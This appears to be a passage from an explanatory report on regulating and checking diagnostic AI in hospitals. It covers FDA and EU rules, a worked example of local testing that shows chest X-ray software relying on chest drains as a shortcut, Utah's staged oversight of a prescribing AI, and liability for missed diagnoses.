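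The American Medical Association disagrees with the article's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told *Wired* that some of the research uses simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some of it contradicts the article. Landymore reports that Whyte cited a *Nature* paper in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots. That is a fair objection to AI working alone, because patients would have to describe their problems without a doctor's help. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. They also say that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, and that language models remain unpredictable in some tests.

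Whyte also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". This doesn't address whether AI diagnoses more accurately. Both sides have interests in the outcome. The AMA represents doctors, Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The same week, the AMA published its own framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which allows that AI will take over some tasks but keeps clinical judgement and accountability with physicians. It does not compare physicians' accuracy with AI's. At its annual meeting earlier in the year, the AMA voted to work towards standards for both the validation and the explainability of AI that supports clinical decisions. It therefore wants explanations as well as evidence that the AI works, while the *JAMA* article bases its case on performance.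 In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel said that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says doctors who work on quality improvement have learned that doing better on a measurable step does not always help patients. This is a problem for any claim based on diagnostic scores. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it provides little evidence about AI working alone. A direct test would compare patient outcomes under each arrangement, but Emanuel and his co-authors say that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit such tests.

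## What must be checked before and after a hospital uses such a system?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union judge diagnostic software mainly by its intended use, its test results and its instructions. A model that relies on a shortcut can satisfy regulators on all three, so a hospital has to do some of the checking itself.

### When US law treats software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. It is guidance and does not bind anyone. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current text, which the FDA issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. To be exempt,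 software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with the kind of medical information clinicians already use, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

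Software that reads X-rays or photographs of moles fails the first condition, so it is always a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device, partly because nobody has time to review the basis for the alarm in an emergency. But a program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may be exempt.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The FDA also recommends that they name any groups in which the software's performance is untested or varies widely. One FDA example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because its developer did not disclose the inputs, the mix of sites and patients, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

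A clinician could review all of this and still miss a shortcut. For example, a program might list an abnormal blood test as a key variable when its estimate rose because someone ordered the test at three in the morning. The doctor can confirm that the result is abnormal without learning that the timing affected the estimate. The FDA's recommendations do not include testing whether the listed variables produced the output. The condition also does not help with X-ray models, which are devices whether or not anyone can review the basis for their output.

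The main change in 2026 is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation of the third condition, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the update incremental. Under the update, a program may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If a developer uses the model's own probabilities to decide when the alternatives are improbable enough, a shortcut could produce a confident single answer, and the doctor would have no list to compare it with.

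### What FDA review can catch

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

This review covers more than pooled accuracy. For software that moves urgent scans up the reading queue, US regulations require the manufacturer to summarise results by relevant factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These summaries could reveal a model's dependence on one scanner, but they would reveal a dependence on chest drains only if the manufacturer or the FDA considered drains a relevant factor.

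In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from this review under certain conditions. It argued that radiologists readily notice changes that affect a product's safety. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, replying that a patient's true condition may remain unknown until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis. For example, telling a true alarm from a false one after a screening mammogram often requires a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had also warned that failures may be silent and appear only as missed findings or delayed diagnoses.

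The review does find problems. The FDA said that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of weaknesses in the performance testing or its results.

The FDA has not finished its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to complete it in the year starting October 2026 and to draft guidance on generative AI. For now, generative AI is covered only by a discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper explores testing these devices on benchmarks and then confirming that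 they work in realistic conditions. Testing in realistic conditions matters more for detecting shortcuts, because a model can answer many benchmark questions without the image.

MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation speeds up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

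### The European Union's rules

Diagnostic software sold in the EU must already comply with the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation, called a notified body, usually checks the manufacturer's evidence before sale. Software that needs this check also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on transparency and human oversight.

Those duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including triage of emergency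 patients.

From August 2028, four articles of the Act will matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Would it expose a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Manufacturer | Examine training and test data for biases that could harm health | Possibly, if the manufacturer looks for the right cue |
| 13 | Manufacturer | State the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people | Only if the groups match the shortcut |
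| 14 | Manufacturer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Unlikely |
| 26 | Hospital | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report risks | Only if monitoring separates the right groups |

A manufacturer could report results by age and sex under Article 13 without reporting them separately for patients with and without drains. Article 14 depends on clinicians noticing errors, but in experiments they often missed them, even when they had a heat map and were free to ignore the AI.

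The amending law also requires hospitals and other organisations using AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Previously, they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. Hospitals may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This makes it easier to compare a model's results between ethnic groups, but nobody has to do so.

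The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission can limit AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations that have a commercial interest in independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could put patients at risk.

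### Testing on the hospital's own patients

The American College of Radiology (ACR) wants each site to manage the quality of its AI before, during and after deployment, and plans to accredit practices that do.

The hospital wants software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those images first. The manufacturer reports that it detects 87% of them. The hospital runs the software on 2,300 of its past X-rays. Radiologists label the images again, without seeing the software's output, and record whether a drain is visible.

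| | Collapsed lungs detected | False alarms in other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 190 of 200 (95%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| No drain | 66 of 100 (66%) | 74 of 1,850 (4%) |
| All | 256 of 300 (85%) | 119 of 2,000 (6%) |

The overall figure is close to the manufacturer's claim, but the software misses a third of the patients who still need treatment. Untreated collapses might be smaller and harder to see, so the hospital should also compare collapses of similar size. Size can't explain the false alarms, because those patients have no collapsed lung. The false alarm rate is 30% with a drain and 4% without one, which suggests that the software reacts to the drain.

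The software could harm patients even if radiologists read every image correctly, because it would move many treated patients to the front of the queue and some untreated patients would wait longer.

Recording drains takes work, but hospitals usually store the ward and the scanner with each image. Suppose 50 of the 300 collapsed lungs came from the emergency department and only five of those patients had a drain. At the rates in the table, the software would detect about 69% of the 50. A hospital that had never thought of drains would still see a problem in that department and could investigate. It should also compare detection rates between portable and fixed machines, and between patients by age, sex and, where it has the data, ethnicity.

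*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests reviewing a model if the share of cases it detects differs by more than 5 percentage points between groups. The rule was written for triage in general practice, but a hospital could use it too. With 100 cases in each group and a true detection rate of 90% in both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points about one time in five. The hospital would need about 280 cases per group before a 5-point gap was clearly more than chance. A gap above the threshold is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut.

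### Silent running and later changes

In the example, the hospital sends its findings to the manufacturer, which supplies a corrected version. The hospital repeats the first test, then runs the new version silently for three months. The software scores every new X-ray during that time, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see the results.

Silent running can reveal problems that tests on old images do not, such as failed uploads or trouble reading X-rays from a new machine. It also keeps the software from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. Someone outside the treating team should still review the alerts promptly, in case the software has found a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed.

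Suppose that during this period the software detects 51 (85%) of 60 collapsed lungs that have no drain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%, so a cautious hospital might extend the silent run. Even then, the hospital can't learn how doctors will respond to the software until they start using it.

After that, the hospital has to watch for changes. It can keep a fixed set of its own X-rays and test every software update on them. Those images all come from the old scanners, so the hospital would need new images to check the effect of a new scanner. Hospitals may not hear about every update. When the FDA refused the Harrison.ai petition, it encouraged manufacturers to use predetermined change control plans, which let them make updates that the agency has authorised in advance. A hospital's contract could require the manufacturer to announce every update.

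### Reporting errors

Hospital records seldom link a missed diagnosis to the AI, but the AI may still contribute to one. Karraz and Shahin (2026) suggest in *MDEF-AI* that when a program returns "no findings", the radiologist may feel reassured and look less carefully. They call this hypothesis "AI omission trust" and have not measured how often it happens.

A hospital can make such errors easier to trace by storing the software's output and version number for every X-ray. Its incident form should have a field for what the software showed, including when it showed nothing. Staff could also find unreported misses by searching each month for patients diagnosed with a collapsed lung within two days of an X-ray that the software had not flagged.

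When a device may have contributed to a patient's death, a US hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. When a device may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer. But this duty begins only when the hospital learns of the device's possible role, so neither the FDA nor the manufacturer will receive a report of a missed diagnosis that the hospital blames entirely on a doctor.

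### Utah's staged oversight

In Utah, doctors' oversight of a prescribing AI loosens in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm it can do.

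The stages depend on the number of patients, which is simple but provides little information about rare groups. Even after 500 patients without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%. A group that makes up 5% of patients would account for only about five of the first 100 and 25 of the first 500, and the AI could be wrong about many of these patients without the overall results looking bad.

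A hospital using the same numbers for X-rays would learn even less. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, 500 of them would include only about ten cases, most of which might already have been treated with a drain. It would make more sense to relax oversight after checking the system on a set number of untreated collapsed lungs than after a set number of patients.

### Who may be liable

A US patient harmed by a missed diagnosis could sue the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer. The doctor is liable for negligence if their care fell below what a competent doctor would have provided. Courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so it is unclear when a doctor is negligent for relying on a wrong all-clear or overriding a correct alert. The hospital may be responsible for its employees' mistakes and for choosing or monitoring the software badly.

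FDA clearance does not necessarily protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked many such claims for devices approved through the stricter premarket approval process. State courts differ on whether software by itself is a "product" under product liability law. Even if it is, the patient would have to show that a defect caused the missed diagnosis, which is difficult without the manufacturer's data or the hospital's logs.

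The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for patients. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective if the patient shows that a defect was likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025, so national law still governs most negligence claims against doctors and hospitals.

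In Utah, responsibility is fairly easy to assign while a physician approves each prescription. It becomes less clear when the physician sees only a weekly sample and the harmed patient's prescription was not in it.

Local testing also creates a legal risk for the hospital. In the X-ray example, a hospital that found the difference between patients with and without drains but kept using the software unchanged would have created strong evidence against itself. A hospital that never tested might argue that it had relied on the FDA's clearance. Courts have not settled whether to accept that argument or treat the lack of local testing as negligence.
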